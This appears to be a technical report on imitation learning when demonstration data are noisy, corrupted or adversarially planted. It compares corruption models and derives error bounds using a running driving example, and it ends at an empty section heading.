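# Imitation learning robust to corrupted and adversarial demonstrations

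## How learning from demonstrations works, and why a few bad ones matter

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying recorded behavior, usually human behavior, instead of by trial and error against a score. Engineers use it when showing a task is easier than writing down what counts as doing it well, and typical cases are driving and gripping an object with a robot arm. Language models are another example. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats predicting the next word of a text as a special case of copying the next recorded action.

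Most of the theory assumes that every recording comes from one competent expert, but real collections come from many people and machines. Some drivers are tired, some sensors fail, and someone may have added recordings to spoil the result. How much damage a few bad recordings can do depends on what the standard method computes and which guarantees hold when the data are clean.

### The setting

A task consists of steps. At each step the system is in some state (for a car, the camera image and the speed), takes an action (steer, brake), and moves to a new state that depends on the previous state and the action. A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state s, the probability π(a|s) of each action a. A demonstration, or trajectory, is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run of the task. Each step is a state-action pair, and the number of steps is the horizon, H.

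The example used throughout is a dataset of 1,000 demonstrations of a driving task. Each demonstration has 100 steps (H = 100), so the dataset contains 100,000 state-action pairs. At each step, the car chooses an action from a finite set, say twenty steering angles.

The learner's goal is to match the policy of the clean expert. An expert who drives the route many times visits some states often (the middle of the lane) and others almost never (the ditch). *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) represents how often each state is visited as the distribution of states at each step, averaged over the steps. This distribution depends on who is driving, so a learner with slightly different habits will meet slightly different states, including some for which it has no recordings.

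Performance means expected total reward, which the learner never observes. Regret is the clean expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. The total reward of a run lies between 0 and some number R. For example, R = 1 if only arriving safely counts, and R = 100 if each of the 100 steps can earn a point.

### Copying actions, or inferring what they were for

Behavioral cloning is the simplest method. It takes a class Π of candidate policies and picks the one with the lowest average log loss on the N recorded pairs:

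(1/N) · Σ −log π(a|s)

The loss on a recorded action is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the policy gives it. The loss is 0.01 at probability 0.99, 0.69 at 0.5, and 9.21 at 0.0001. Minimizing the average loss is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the whole demonstrations. The probability of a demonstration also includes the chances of moving from state to state, but those are the same for every candidate policy, so they don't affect which policy maximizes the likelihood.

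Inverse reinforcement learning takes a detour. It first infers the reward function that would explain the behavior, then looks for a policy that earns a lot of that reward. For this it needs a model of how people's choices depend on their rewards. Early work assumed that people act optimally, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces how the field moved on to people who choose well but noisily. The usual version is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions with higher probability:

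P(a|s) ∝ exp(β · Q*(s,a))

Q*(s,a) is the expected total reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Choices are random when β is zero and become perfect as β approaches infinity (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). Suppose the driver must either brake or not, and Q* is one unit higher for braking. The driver then brakes 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

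The effect of bad data on the inferred reward depends a good deal on β. At β = 5, the odds that a driver chooses an action with a reward two units lower than the alternative are about 1 to 22,000. An observer who assumes the driver is careful and sees that action once will take it as strong evidence that the driver wanted something else. If the driver merely slipped, the observer infers the wrong reward.

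### Errors that compound

For about a decade, the standard view of behavioral cloning was pessimistic. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give the informal argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability p at each step of an H-step episode, measured on the states the expert visits. Its first error comes at step t with probability p(1−p)^(t−1). That error takes it to a state the expert never visited, and in the worst case it does not recover during the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Summing over t gives an expected loss of at most H²p.

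In the driving example, a learner with an error rate of one in a thousand loses about 4.9 of the 100 steps. Without compounding it would lose 0.1. On a 200-step route, the same error rate loses about 19 steps, nearly four times as many. Ross and colleagues state the H²p bound as a theorem and point to problems where the loss does grow this fast. Their remedy, DAgger, has the expert label the states that the learner reaches. Roboticists still use the compounding argument. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes small errors that carry a robot into states the demonstrations are unlikely to contain, where it makes further errors.

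### Two distances between distributions

The newer and more favorable result relies on a measure of how far apart two policies are. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, the total variation distance is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)|, and the squared Hellinger distance is the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))². Some papers, including *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), put a factor of ½ in front of the Hellinger sum. This report omits it, so the squared distance runs from 0 to 2.

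A choice with two outcomes shows how total variation and squared Hellinger distance differ. If the expert always brakes at a certain junction and the learner brakes 99% of the time, total variation is 0.01 and squared Hellinger distance is also about 0.01. If the expert brakes 50% of the time and the learner 51%, total variation is still 0.01, but squared Hellinger distance is only 0.0001. Hellinger distance reflects how easily we can tell two distributions apart from data. One recorded failure to brake rules out a driver who always brakes, while telling 50% from 51% takes thousands of observations.

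Both distances also apply to distributions over whole runs. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, regret can't exceed the total variation distance between the expert's distribution over runs and the learner's.

### What holds when the data are clean

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth isn't inherent in behavioral cloning. Let n be the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of candidate policies, and δ a small failure probability. If the clean expert is one of the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy with the lowest log loss satisfies

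squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions over runs ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n

This bound does not contain H. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, regret is then at most 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n. With 1,000 demonstrations, a million candidate policies, δ = 1% and R = 1, this is 0.15, so the learner's chance of arriving safely is at most 15 percentage points below the expert's. The figure is the same for a 1,000-step route. The older analysis has an extra factor of H, which in this example (ignoring constants) gives a bound of 1.8. That bound guarantees nothing, because regret here can't exceed 1.

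The improvement comes from counting runs that contain a mistake instead of counting individual mistakes. The expert and the learner produce identical runs until they first disagree, so the chance that a run contains any disagreement is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. A bound on that chance measured on the expert's states therefore also holds on the learner's. For two deterministic policies, the squared Hellinger distance is twice this chance, as *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Log loss controls this distance directly. Counting wrong actions step by step controls only the average error per step, and converting that to an error per run brings back the factor of H.

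This result requires that the number of candidate policies not grow with the length of the task, which in practice means that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If each step has its own rule, log|Π| grows in proportion to H. If each step is also worth a point, the quadratic growth returns, and Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no method avoids it in that case. An expert who sometimes acts at random is also harder to match. Regret then shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, because it is hard to tell similar probabilities apart, such as 50% and 51%.

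In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, regret stayed flat as the horizon grew. It rose with the horizon in a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences required a more complex policy.

Continuous actions are a bigger problem. If the expert steers at exactly 3 degrees and the learner steers at 3.01, both distances between them are at their maximum. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are continuous, smooth, deterministic imitators can make errors that grow exponentially with the horizon, even in stable systems with a perfectly clean expert. One way to recover the log|Π|/n rate is to round the actions to a grid, which is why the steering angles here come from a finite set. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) extends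 the rate to rounded actions.

### One bad action against ninety-nine good ones

Log loss grows without limit as the probability a model gives a recorded action approaches zero. With clean data this does little harm, because actions with very large losses are rare. Suppose an expert takes an action once in ten thousand visits to a state. A model that matches the expert gives that action probability 0.0001 and has a loss of 9.21 each time it appears, which adds only 0.0001 × 9.21, or about 0.0009, to the average loss. In corrupted data, how often a bad action appears doesn't depend on the expert's probabilities, so actions with very large losses may no longer be rare.

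A dataset might contain 100 recordings of the same situation. In 99 of them, the driver takes the good action, to which a good policy gives probability 0.99. In the other, the recorded action is a swerve into the oncoming lane, to which that policy gives probability 0.0001. The 99 good actions together add 0.99 to the policy's negative log-likelihood loss, while the swerve adds 9.21, over nine times as much.

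The table compares this policy with two others on the same 100 pairs. The last column is for a 100-step run in which the situation recurs at every step.

| Policy | P(good action) | P(swerve) | Loss on 99 good pairs | Loss on the swerve | Total | Runs with at least one swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good policy | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 9.21 | 10.21 | 1% |
| Best fit to the data | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 5.60 | 63% |
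| Worse alternative | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.08 | 3.00 | 8.07 | 99% |

If the policy class is flexible enough, the fitted policy reproduces the frequencies in the data. The probability of a swerve at each step rises a hundredfold, to 0.01. The increase comes entirely from actions other than the good one, whose probability stays the same. Because a run has many steps, the share of runs that contain a swerve rises from 1% to 63%.

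A neural network computes a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the recorded action's score is π(a|s) − 1, as *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) notes for language models. Each good pair therefore pushes up the good action's score with a gradient of size 0.01, while the single bad pair pushes up the swerve's score with a gradient of size 0.9999. The size of each gradient stays below 1 even though the loss has no upper limit, but the bad pair still pushes about as hard as the 99 good ones combined.

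With a less flexible policy class, training can select a policy that is worse than one that copies the frequencies in the data. Suppose the only candidates are the first and third policies in the table. The third swerves five times as often as the data do, but minimizing log loss still selects it because its loss is 8.07, against 10.21 for the first. Any rival that splits its probability between the two actions and gives the swerve up to about 7% would also have a lower loss than the good policy. Such restrictions are common in practice, since a network that uses the same parameters in every state can't change its behavior in one state without changing it in others.

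Rohatgi and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of failure using two candidate policies. Here is their construction with numbers close to the driving example. Policy A matches the expert everywhere except in snow, which occurs in one demonstration out of 1,000, and there it gives each of the 100 recorded actions probability 0.0001. Its total loss is 921. Policy B handles snow perfectly, but on 900 ordinary demonstrations it gives the first recorded action a probability of only 0.8. Its total loss is 201, so behavioral cloning returns B, even though B goes wrong in about 18% of runs and A in only 0.1%. If the probabilities can get arbitrarily close to zero, the gap between the chosen policy and the better candidate can be arbitrarily large, and collecting more data doesn't close it.

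The snow recordings in that construction are genuine, and the problem arises because neither candidate is the expert. But if we replace the snowy run with a planted one and let A be the clean expert, the sums are the same. The clean-data guarantee doesn't help here because it concerns closeness to the source of the recordings, which is now a mixture of the expert and someone else.

Experimental results match the arithmetic. In *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained policies for a simulated hopping robot while corrupting up to 20% of the state-action pairs. The reward earned by plain behavioral cloning fell drastically as the corrupted share rose. They attribute this to the average in the objective, which a minority of extreme values can shift by any amount, and replace it with a more robust estimate.

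Ignoring improbable actions would be a simpler fix, but it can discard useful demonstrations along with bad ones. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* also raises this problem for language-model fine-tuning, where people have tried giving improbable targets less weight or none. A half-trained policy may assign a probability of 0.0001 both to a swerve into traffic and to an emergency stop for a child on the road, and the learner badly needs the recording of the stop.

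## Models of corruption, from random mistakes to an adversary

Whether a learner can discard a swerve that an attacker planted in driving demonstrations, yet keep a genuine emergency stop, depends on how the bad data arose. Most of the literature uses one of five models of corruption, which range from random mistakes, such as a driver's hand slipping, to an adversary who reads the whole dataset before editing it. A guarantee that holds under one model can fail under another, even when both assume "1% corruption".

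### Mistakes at random

Under Boltzmann rationality, P(a|s) ∝ exp(β · Q*(s,a)), a demonstrator is less likely to make mistakes that lose more reward. At β = 1, a driver takes the worse of two steering angles almost half the time if they differ by 0.1 units of reward, but almost never if they differ by ten.

A single β makes every recorded action equally trustworthy. Zheng, Liu and Ni, in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, instead give each state-action pair its own unknown reliability β, between 0 and 1. The probability of an action is then an average over the possible reliabilities:

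P(a|s) = ∫ P(a|s, β) · p(β) dβ

They want most reliabilities to be close to 1 and a few close to 0, so they write β = exp(−γ²) and give γ a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak keeps most actions reliable, and the tails allow a few to be almost random.

A simpler version with only two values of β shows the effect. Suppose 99% of actions have β = 1 and 1% have β = 0, which makes all twenty steering angles equally likely. An observer sees an action whose probability is 1/22,000 at β = 1 and 1/20 at β = 0, and calculates a chance of about 92% that the action had β = 0. The observer can then treat the action as a slip rather than conclude that the driver wanted something else.

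The noisy expert model of Sriraman and colleagues leaves rewards out altogether. At each step the expert errs with probability η:

π_η(a|s) = (1 − η) · π*(a|s) + η · ν(a|s)

Here π* is the clean expert and ν is a rule for choosing the action when the expert errs. The rule could pick a random steering angle or always turn hard left. The two-value example above uses this formula with η = 1% and a uniform ν.

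If η and ν are unknown, the recordings may not determine the clean expert. A driver who brakes on 80% of visits to a junction could always mean to brake but slip 20% of the time, or could mean to brake only 80% of the time. Sriraman and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the clean expert always takes the same action in the same state and that ν gives no action a probability above some ρ. The expert's action then remains the most likely one as long as η(1 + ρ) < 1.

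### Bad demonstrators and planted data

Large collections usually have many contributors, and some of them are simply worse at the task. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, model the recorded pairs as a mixture:

ρ′(s,a) = (1 − ε) · ρ_E(s,a) + ε · ρ_N(s,a), with ε < ½

ρ_E(s,a) is how often a pair occurs when the expert drives, and ρ_N(s,a) is the same for a non-expert. The non-expert can follow any policy with a lower expected reward.

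The share of bad recordings can differ a lot from state to state, because non-experts end up in different places than the expert. If ε is 10% and non-experts reach the road shoulder nine times as often as the expert does, half of all recordings from the shoulder are bad. All recordings from the ditch are bad, because the expert never goes there.

This formula has no record of who drove. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that the learner knows which person made each recording but not how good that person is. Demonstrator i has an expertise eᵢ(s) between 0 and 1 and acts according to

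πᵢ(a|s) = eᵢ(s) · π*(a|s) + (1 − eᵢ(s)) / (number of actions)

This is the noisy expert model with a uniform ν and an error rate of 1 − eᵢ(s), which varies with the demonstrator and the situation. For example, one demonstrator may be good at washing dishes but poor at vacuuming.

Huber contamination drops all assumptions about the bad data except their share:

P′ = (1 − ε) · P + ε · Q

P is the clean distribution, and Q can be any distribution. A data point can be a pair or a whole trajectory. Tangkaratt and colleagues' mixture is the special case in which Q comes from a worse policy. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines the corruptor as someone who may know P and the learning method but must fix Q before the data are collected. The bad points are then chosen at random. In the paper's slightly stronger "oblivious" model, the corruptor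 also commits in advance, but the bad points can depend on one another.

Under adversarial replacement, the adversary reads the whole clean dataset, then rewrites any ε fraction of it at will. Liu and colleagues define this model for state-action pairs, with ε below one half. The choice of what to overwrite can matter as much as what replaces it. Suppose only one of the 1,000 demonstrations contains snow. Under Huber contamination with ε = 1%, that demonstration has a 99% chance of being clean. An adversary who may replace a single demonstration can pick that one, leaving the learner with no data about snow.

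Some definitions rule this out. In Minsker's *Asymptotic Normality of Robust Risk Minimizers*, the adversary also inspects the data but can only add to them, so every clean recording survives. This better describes a platform that accepts uploads from strangers and protects its existing files.

### How much it helps to see the data first

Canonne and colleagues note that estimating the mean of a normal distribution to a given accuracy takes about as many samples against an adversary who has seen the data as against one who hasn't. But they prove that deciding whether the mean is zero or some distance from zero can take strictly more samples when the adversary sees the data first.

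*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) gives the example of estimating how many different items a collection contains. In driving terms, suppose 1,000 recordings come from an unknown number of equally common routes. If there are 50,000 routes, about ten pairs of recordings will share a route, and these pairs are the only evidence of how many routes there are. An adversary who sees the data and may delete 1% of it can remove that evidence by deleting one recording from each pair. Deleting ten recordings without seeing the data would break up about one pair in fifty.

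Their main theorem limits this advantage. Take any learner that works on n data points against a corruptor who commits in advance. Collect m points instead, let the adversary inspect and corrupt them, and run the same learner on a random subsample of n. Its chance of success changes by at most δ if m is of the order of

n⁴ · (ln d)² / δ⁴

where d is the number of different values into which the corruptor can turn one data point. In principle, then, keeping a dataset secret adds little protection that a larger dataset and random subsampling wouldn't provide. In practice the numbers are hopeless. For 1,000 trajectories with twenty possible actions at each of 100 steps, ln d is about 300 even if only the actions can change. With δ = 0.1, m comes to roughly 10²¹ trajectories. The true requirement may be far smaller, since Blanc and Valiant prove only that some polynomial increase is necessary.

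### Errors that change what happens next

Suppose a recording shows a jerk to the left at step 40. If the driver really did it, the recording then shows the car out of its lane and the driver steering back. If someone edited the action into the file afterwards, the recording shows the car continuing down the middle of the lane. Checking each action against the next state could catch the edit, but not the real mistake, because that action matches the state that follows it.

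Real mistakes can be useful because the demonstrations then show how the expert recovers. Sriraman and colleagues mention DART, a method that deliberately adds noise while the expert is acting so that the demonstrations include corrections. But everything after a slip comes from states the clean expert might never have reached. They prove that, in the worst case, this makes the number of demonstrations needed grow exponentially with the horizon.

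Disturbances that last for several steps cause a different problem. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, consider a drone pilot in a persistent wind and a driver with sticky brakes. What the expert intends differs from what the recording shows:

a_t = π*(s_t) + u_t + u_{t−1}

Here actions are numbers, such as a heading, and u_t is the disturbance that arises at step t and lasts into the next step. The term u_{t−1} also affected the previous action, so it helped determine the current state s_t. A gust that pushed the drone left is still turning it left. In the recordings, drones that are too far left therefore tend to turn further left, and behavioral cloning learns to do the same, even with more data of the same kind. Swamy and colleagues use earlier states, which the current disturbance cannot have influenced, to separate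 the pilot's intention from the wind.

In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) extend this to disturbances that last up to k steps. They point out that if a disturbance never fades, it can't be distinguished from the expert's intention using the recordings. Noise that only alters the records is a special case of their framework.

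The table sets the five models side by side.

| Model | What is random and what is chosen | Does the corruptor see the clean data? | Usual unit | Do errors change later states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | All mistakes are random, and costly ones are rare | There is no corruptor | Pair | Yes |
| Noisy expert | The timing of errors is random; ν can be any fixed rule | No | Pair | Yes |
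| Mixture of demonstrators | The bad share is random; its content comes from a worse policy | No | Pair or demonstrator | Yes, within the non-expert's own runs |
| Huber contamination | Which points are bad is random; their content is chosen | No, only their distribution | Pair or trajectory | Only if the bad points are whole runs |
| Adversarial replacement | Both are chosen | Yes | Pair or trajectory | No, the edit comes after recording |

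### One percent of what?

The running example has 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps each. In all three of the following cases, "1% corruption" means about 1,000 bad pairs:

- A noisy expert with η = 1% completes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of trajectories without an error. The other 630 or so contain at least one.
- An adversary who rewrites 1% of trajectories leaves 99% of them untouched. The ten bad ones can be bad from start to finish.
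- An adversary who rewrites 1% of pairs can put them all into ten trajectories, or put one into each of the 1,000 and leave none untouched.

In general, rewriting a fraction ε of the pairs can corrupt up to a fraction H · ε of the trajectories. Suppose a method works as long as fewer than half of the trajectories are bad. On the 100-step task, it is guaranteed to work against an adversary who edits pairs only if ε is below 0.5%. With a noisy expert on the same task, the expected share of bad trajectories stays below half only if η is below about 0.7%. Both limits shrink as the task gets longer.

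The corrupted fraction also depends on whether we count drivers or trajectories. If 50 drivers each supply 20 trajectories, one bad driver is 2% of the drivers and supplies 2% of the trajectories. If that driver instead supplies 200 of the 1,000 trajectories, they are still 2% of the drivers but supply 20% of the trajectories.

The unit also affects which theorems apply. Statisticians define Huber contamination for independent data points. Separate runs can reasonably be treated as independent, but the pairs within a run aren't, because each state depends on the previous action. Liu and colleagues use a different proof technique for this reason.

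It's tempting to think of a noisy expert as a mild case of worst-case contamination, so that any method able to withstand an adversary would easily cope with a few slips. For trajectories this is wrong. With probability (1 − η)^H the expert makes no error during a run, and such runs follow exactly the clean expert's distribution. The noisy expert is therefore a case of Huber contamination by trajectory with

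ε = 1 − (1 − η)^H

which is 63% in the example. Guarantees for arbitrary contamination stop at one half at the latest, because beyond that point the corruptor could pass off another policy as the majority.

Robustness to random noise doesn't imply robustness to planted trajectories either. A planted trajectory might contain 100 wrong actions in a row. If a noisy expert errs independently at each step with probability η = 1%, the chance of 100 consecutive errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰, so a method that relies on the noise model effectively rules out even one such trajectory. Neither family of models contains the other at comparable rates, since mild noise in every trajectory can also exceed what a trajectory-level method tolerates.

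When corruption is counted in state-action pairs, a guarantee against an adversary can also cover random errors, provided the errors affect only the record. If a logging fault changes each recorded action independently with probability 1%, it will almost always change fewer than 1,100 of the 100,000 pairs, so a guarantee against an adversary who can rewrite 1.1% of pairs covers it. Mistakes in the driving itself, however, also change which states the later pairs come from, including the pairs in which the driver does everything right.

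### Hard cases

A tired demonstrator makes real driving mistakes, which affect where the car goes. The noisy expert model captures this effect, but its constant η ignores the way such mistakes cluster. Beliaev and colleagues' model lets the error rate vary with the state, which helps if the recorded state contains a clue to tiredness, such as the time of day. Zheng and colleagues' model can assign low reliability to every action in a bad stretch, although its prior treats each action separately. If 2% of the trajectories come from exhausted drivers, Huber contamination by trajectory covers them without modeling tiredness. If every driver is slightly tired, that approach fails and only the noise models still apply.

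A faulty sensor that occasionally logs the wrong steering angle corrupts individual pairs after the driver has acted, and contamination by pair describes this well. A frozen camera is harder to model. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian but the recorded image shows an empty road, the action is right and the state is wrong. Boltzmann noise and the noisy expert model don't cover this, since both only disturb actions. Minsker notes that many classical methods of robust regression also allow outliers in the response (here, the action) but not in the inputs. Huber contamination and adversarial replacement allow corruption in both states and actions. If the camera stays frozen for a whole run, corruption should be counted by trajectory instead of by pair.

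**Taxi drivers who detour for profit.** Zheng and colleagues use this example alongside that of inexperienced drivers who misjudge the roads. The dishonest driver is competent but maximizes a different reward. Their model treats each wrong turn as a separate unreliable action, but a detour is a consistent series of wrong turns. At η = 1%, a noisy expert would make ten wrong turns in a row once in 10²⁰ attempts. The mixture of demonstrators fits better because the detour comes from a stable policy that does worse by the passenger's standard. Adversarial replacement also covers this case but is needlessly pessimistic, because these drivers only want a higher fare and haven't seen the dataset or planned around the learner.

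**A group with one shared bad habit.** Independent mistakes scatter, but a habit always points the same way. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who takes the longer route A four days running. The usual Boltzmann model still predicts the shorter route B on day five, with the same confidence as on day one, because under that model earlier choices carry no information about later ones. They propose that people choose a whole policy noisily and then stick to it:

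P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the policy's expected total reward. This captures one person's habit, though it doesn't link the habits of different people. For a coordinated group, the mixture of demonstrators and Huber contamination both work as long as the group is a minority, since Q can put all its weight on a single behavior.

Corrupted trajectories that are a minority of the dataset may still be a majority of those that cover a particular situation. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 trajectories come from drivers who cut the same corner, and only 200 trajectories pass that corner. The corner-cutters then supply 15% of the dataset but 75% of the evidence about the corner. If every driver cuts it, the recordings don't show how the clean expert would take it, and no model of corruption can supply that information.

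Some attacks alter the observations but leave every action as the expert performed it. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) added a small patch to some of the camera images in a driving dataset so that the patch could later serve as a trigger. Boltzmann noise and the noisy expert model can't represent this, because no action is wrong. The label-only corruption that Blanc and Valiant describe can't either, because the adversary may not change the inputs. Adversarial replacement by pair does cover it. Replacement by trajectory covers it only if the altered images are concentrated in a few trajectories. An attacker who edits one image in each of 1,000 trajectories, with 100 pairs per trajectory, changes only 1% of the pairs but alters every trajectory.

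## The error that no method can avoid

With enough clean demonstrations, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the expert. With corrupted demonstrations, the error levels off above zero because a corruptor's additions can make the datasets from two different experts identical. This level depends on ε and on whether the corruptor changes whole trajectories or single state-action pairs.

### Two experts, one dataset

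Take two clean experts, A and B, whose runs follow the distributions P_A and P_B. Under Huber contamination, the corruptor looks for bad data Q_A and Q_B such that

(1 − ε) · P_A + ε · Q_A = (1 − ε) · P_B + ε · Q_B

For each possible run x, it compares P_A(x) with P_B(x) and tops up the smaller one until they match. Both sides then contain (1 − ε) · max(P_A(x), P_B(x)). Summed over all runs, the maximum comes to 1 plus the total variation distance between P_A and P_B, so the topping-up costs (1 − ε) times that distance. The corruptor has a budget of ε, which is enough whenever

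total variation ≤ ε/(1 − ε)

Anything left over goes into identical runs on both sides.

Suppose it snows in 1% of runs. In snow, A takes the valley road and B takes the mountain road, and otherwise they drive identically. The total variation distance between them is then 1%, just below the threshold of 1.01% at ε = 1%. If A is the clean expert, the corruptor adds snowy runs on the mountain road, and if B is the clean expert, the corruptor adds snowy runs on the valley road. Either way, 0.99% of the recordings show the valley road in snow and 0.99% show the mountain road, so collecting more demonstrations would not reveal which expert is clean.

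*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) contains a general theorem of this kind. Under the theorem, no method can guarantee an error of a smaller order than the larger of two quantities. The first is the error that is unavoidable with clean data. The second is the largest error that can result from confusing two candidates within total variation ε/(1 − ε) of each other.

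In the driving example, with a deterministic expert and clean data, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 15 percentage points with 1,000 demonstrations and at most one point with about 15,000. If 1% of the demonstrations are corrupted, collecting many more than 15,000 brings little further benefit.

An adversary who sees the data before corrupting them can do at least as much damage as one who doesn't, because it can ignore what it sees. For distributions over finitely many outcomes, *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) confirms that lower bounds proved under Huber contamination also hold under the stronger models, including adversarial contamination.

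### Rewriting whole trajectories

Confusing two experts does no harm if both earn the same reward, but the learner never observes the reward, so it can't assume they do. Sriraman and colleagues cite a result by Foster and colleagues that, for any two policies, some reward function makes the regret at least a constant times the squared Hellinger distance between their runs.

In the snow example, suppose each of the 100 steps earns a point on the road that the clean expert would take and nothing on the other. Let it snow in 2% of runs, which gives 20 snowy demonstrations out of 1,000. An adversary with ε = 1% rewrites ten of them to show the other road. A learner that now picks a road at random loses 100 points in half of the snowy runs, or one point per run on average. Any other rule does worse against one of the two experts. In general, the adversary can create this tie in a situation that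 occurs in a share 2ε of runs, so the unavoidable regret is at least

½ · 2ε · H = εH

The adversary can erase all evidence about any state that appears in less than a fraction ε of the trajectories. But the damage is limited because the expert rarely encounters such a state. For example, if it snows in fewer than 1% of runs, a learner that always takes the wrong road in snow loses less than one point per run on average.

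For a deterministic expert, the unavoidable error can't be much higher than εH. A learner could try every candidate policy and keep the one that reproduces the most demonstrations in full. The clean expert reproduces at least a share 1 − ε of them, so the chosen policy does too. That policy fails to reproduce at most a share ε of the demonstrations the adversary left intact, and at most another ε from the originals the adversary replaced. Given enough demonstrations, it therefore departs from the expert in at most about 2ε of runs, and its regret is at most about 2εH. Trying every policy is impractical, but it shows that the lower bound is within a factor of two of what is possible.

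### Rewriting single pairs

An adversary who edits individual pairs can target the step that matters most. Suppose the first action of a run is a choice between two unmarked buttons. One starts the car's engine, and the other floods it, after which the car stands still and earns no reward. The expert knows which button is which, but the learner doesn't. Each recording shows the expert pressing the right button and then driving normally for 99 steps, so the two possibilities differ only in the first recorded action.

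If 20% of mornings are cold, 200 of the 1,000 demonstrations contain evidence about the buttons. The adversary swaps the button in 100 of them, which corrupts 100 of the 100,000 pairs, or ε = 0.1%. The learner can then only guess, so it loses 100 points in half of the cold runs, or ten points per run averaged over all runs. If ε is instead the fraction of trajectories corrupted, the same value leads to an average loss of a tenth of a point.

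With pairs as the unit, the budget covers one edit in a share εH of all trajectories, so the adversary can create a tie in a situation that occurs in 2εH of them. The unavoidable regret is then at least

½ · 2εH · H = εH²

as long as 2εH is at most 1. Beyond that point the tie affects every run, and a guess costs H/2. The table applies both formulas to the driving example.

| ε | Trajectories rewritten | Unavoidable regret (points of 100) | Pairs rewritten | Unavoidable regret (points of 100) |
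|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 0.5 | 500 | 50 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 50 |

At 1% corruption, the adversary can rewrite the first action of every trajectory. If every morning is cold, the corrupted dataset is identical to a clean one from an expert who presses the other button. A learner that knows about the corruption can guess at random, which loses 50 points on average. A learner that copies the recordings loses 100 points, which equals εH² and is the maximum possible loss.

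The quadratic limit depends on the learner not knowing how the environment works. If the learner knew what the buttons did, it could see that the recorded press doesn't fit the car's movement afterward, and undo the edit. The εH limit holds even with this knowledge, because an adversary who replaces whole trajectories can insert ones that are physically consistent throughout.

A policy that agrees with as many pairs as possible errs on at most about 2ε of the expert's steps, so by the older H²p bound on compounding errors, εH² is about the worst case. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound for their robust version of behavioral cloning that is also quadratic in the horizon.

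### The breakdown point

At ε = ½ the threshold ε/(1 − ε) reaches 1, the largest value total variation can take, so any two experts are indistinguishable. If 500 demonstrations go clockwise around a roundabout and 500 go counterclockwise, nobody can tell from the recordings alone which half is clean. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) make the same argument for averages in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, noting that half of the data may be an exact copy of the other half, shifted by some large amount.

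An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad value can do this to an average, but it takes bad values in at least half the data to do it to a median. Regret has a maximum, so it can't become arbitrarily large. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* also defines a version that suits bounded errors like this, the smallest share of bad data that can shift the estimate by more than a chosen amount δ.

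This version is more informative for imitation because a policy can fail in one situation with far less corruption than it takes to make it fail everywhere. If a situation appears in 2% of trajectories, an adversary needs to corrupt 1% of all trajectories to create a tie about it. Creating a tie about the first action of every 100-step run requires corrupting 0.5% of state-action pairs.

Imitation learning can tolerate more errors when they are scattered across different actions than when they all favor the same one. Under Sriraman and colleagues' condition, η(1 + ρ) < 1, the noise rate η must stay below one half only if every error can land on the same action (ρ = 1). If errors spread evenly over twenty steering angles, the expert's action stays the most common up to a noise rate of about 95%.

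However, Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of rounds of questions to the expert must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − η(1 + ρ))² as the noise nears its limit, even if the learner can ask about states it has reached itself. At ρ = 1, this factor is 4 for a noise rate of 25% and 100 for a noise rate of 45%.

### When most of the data are bad

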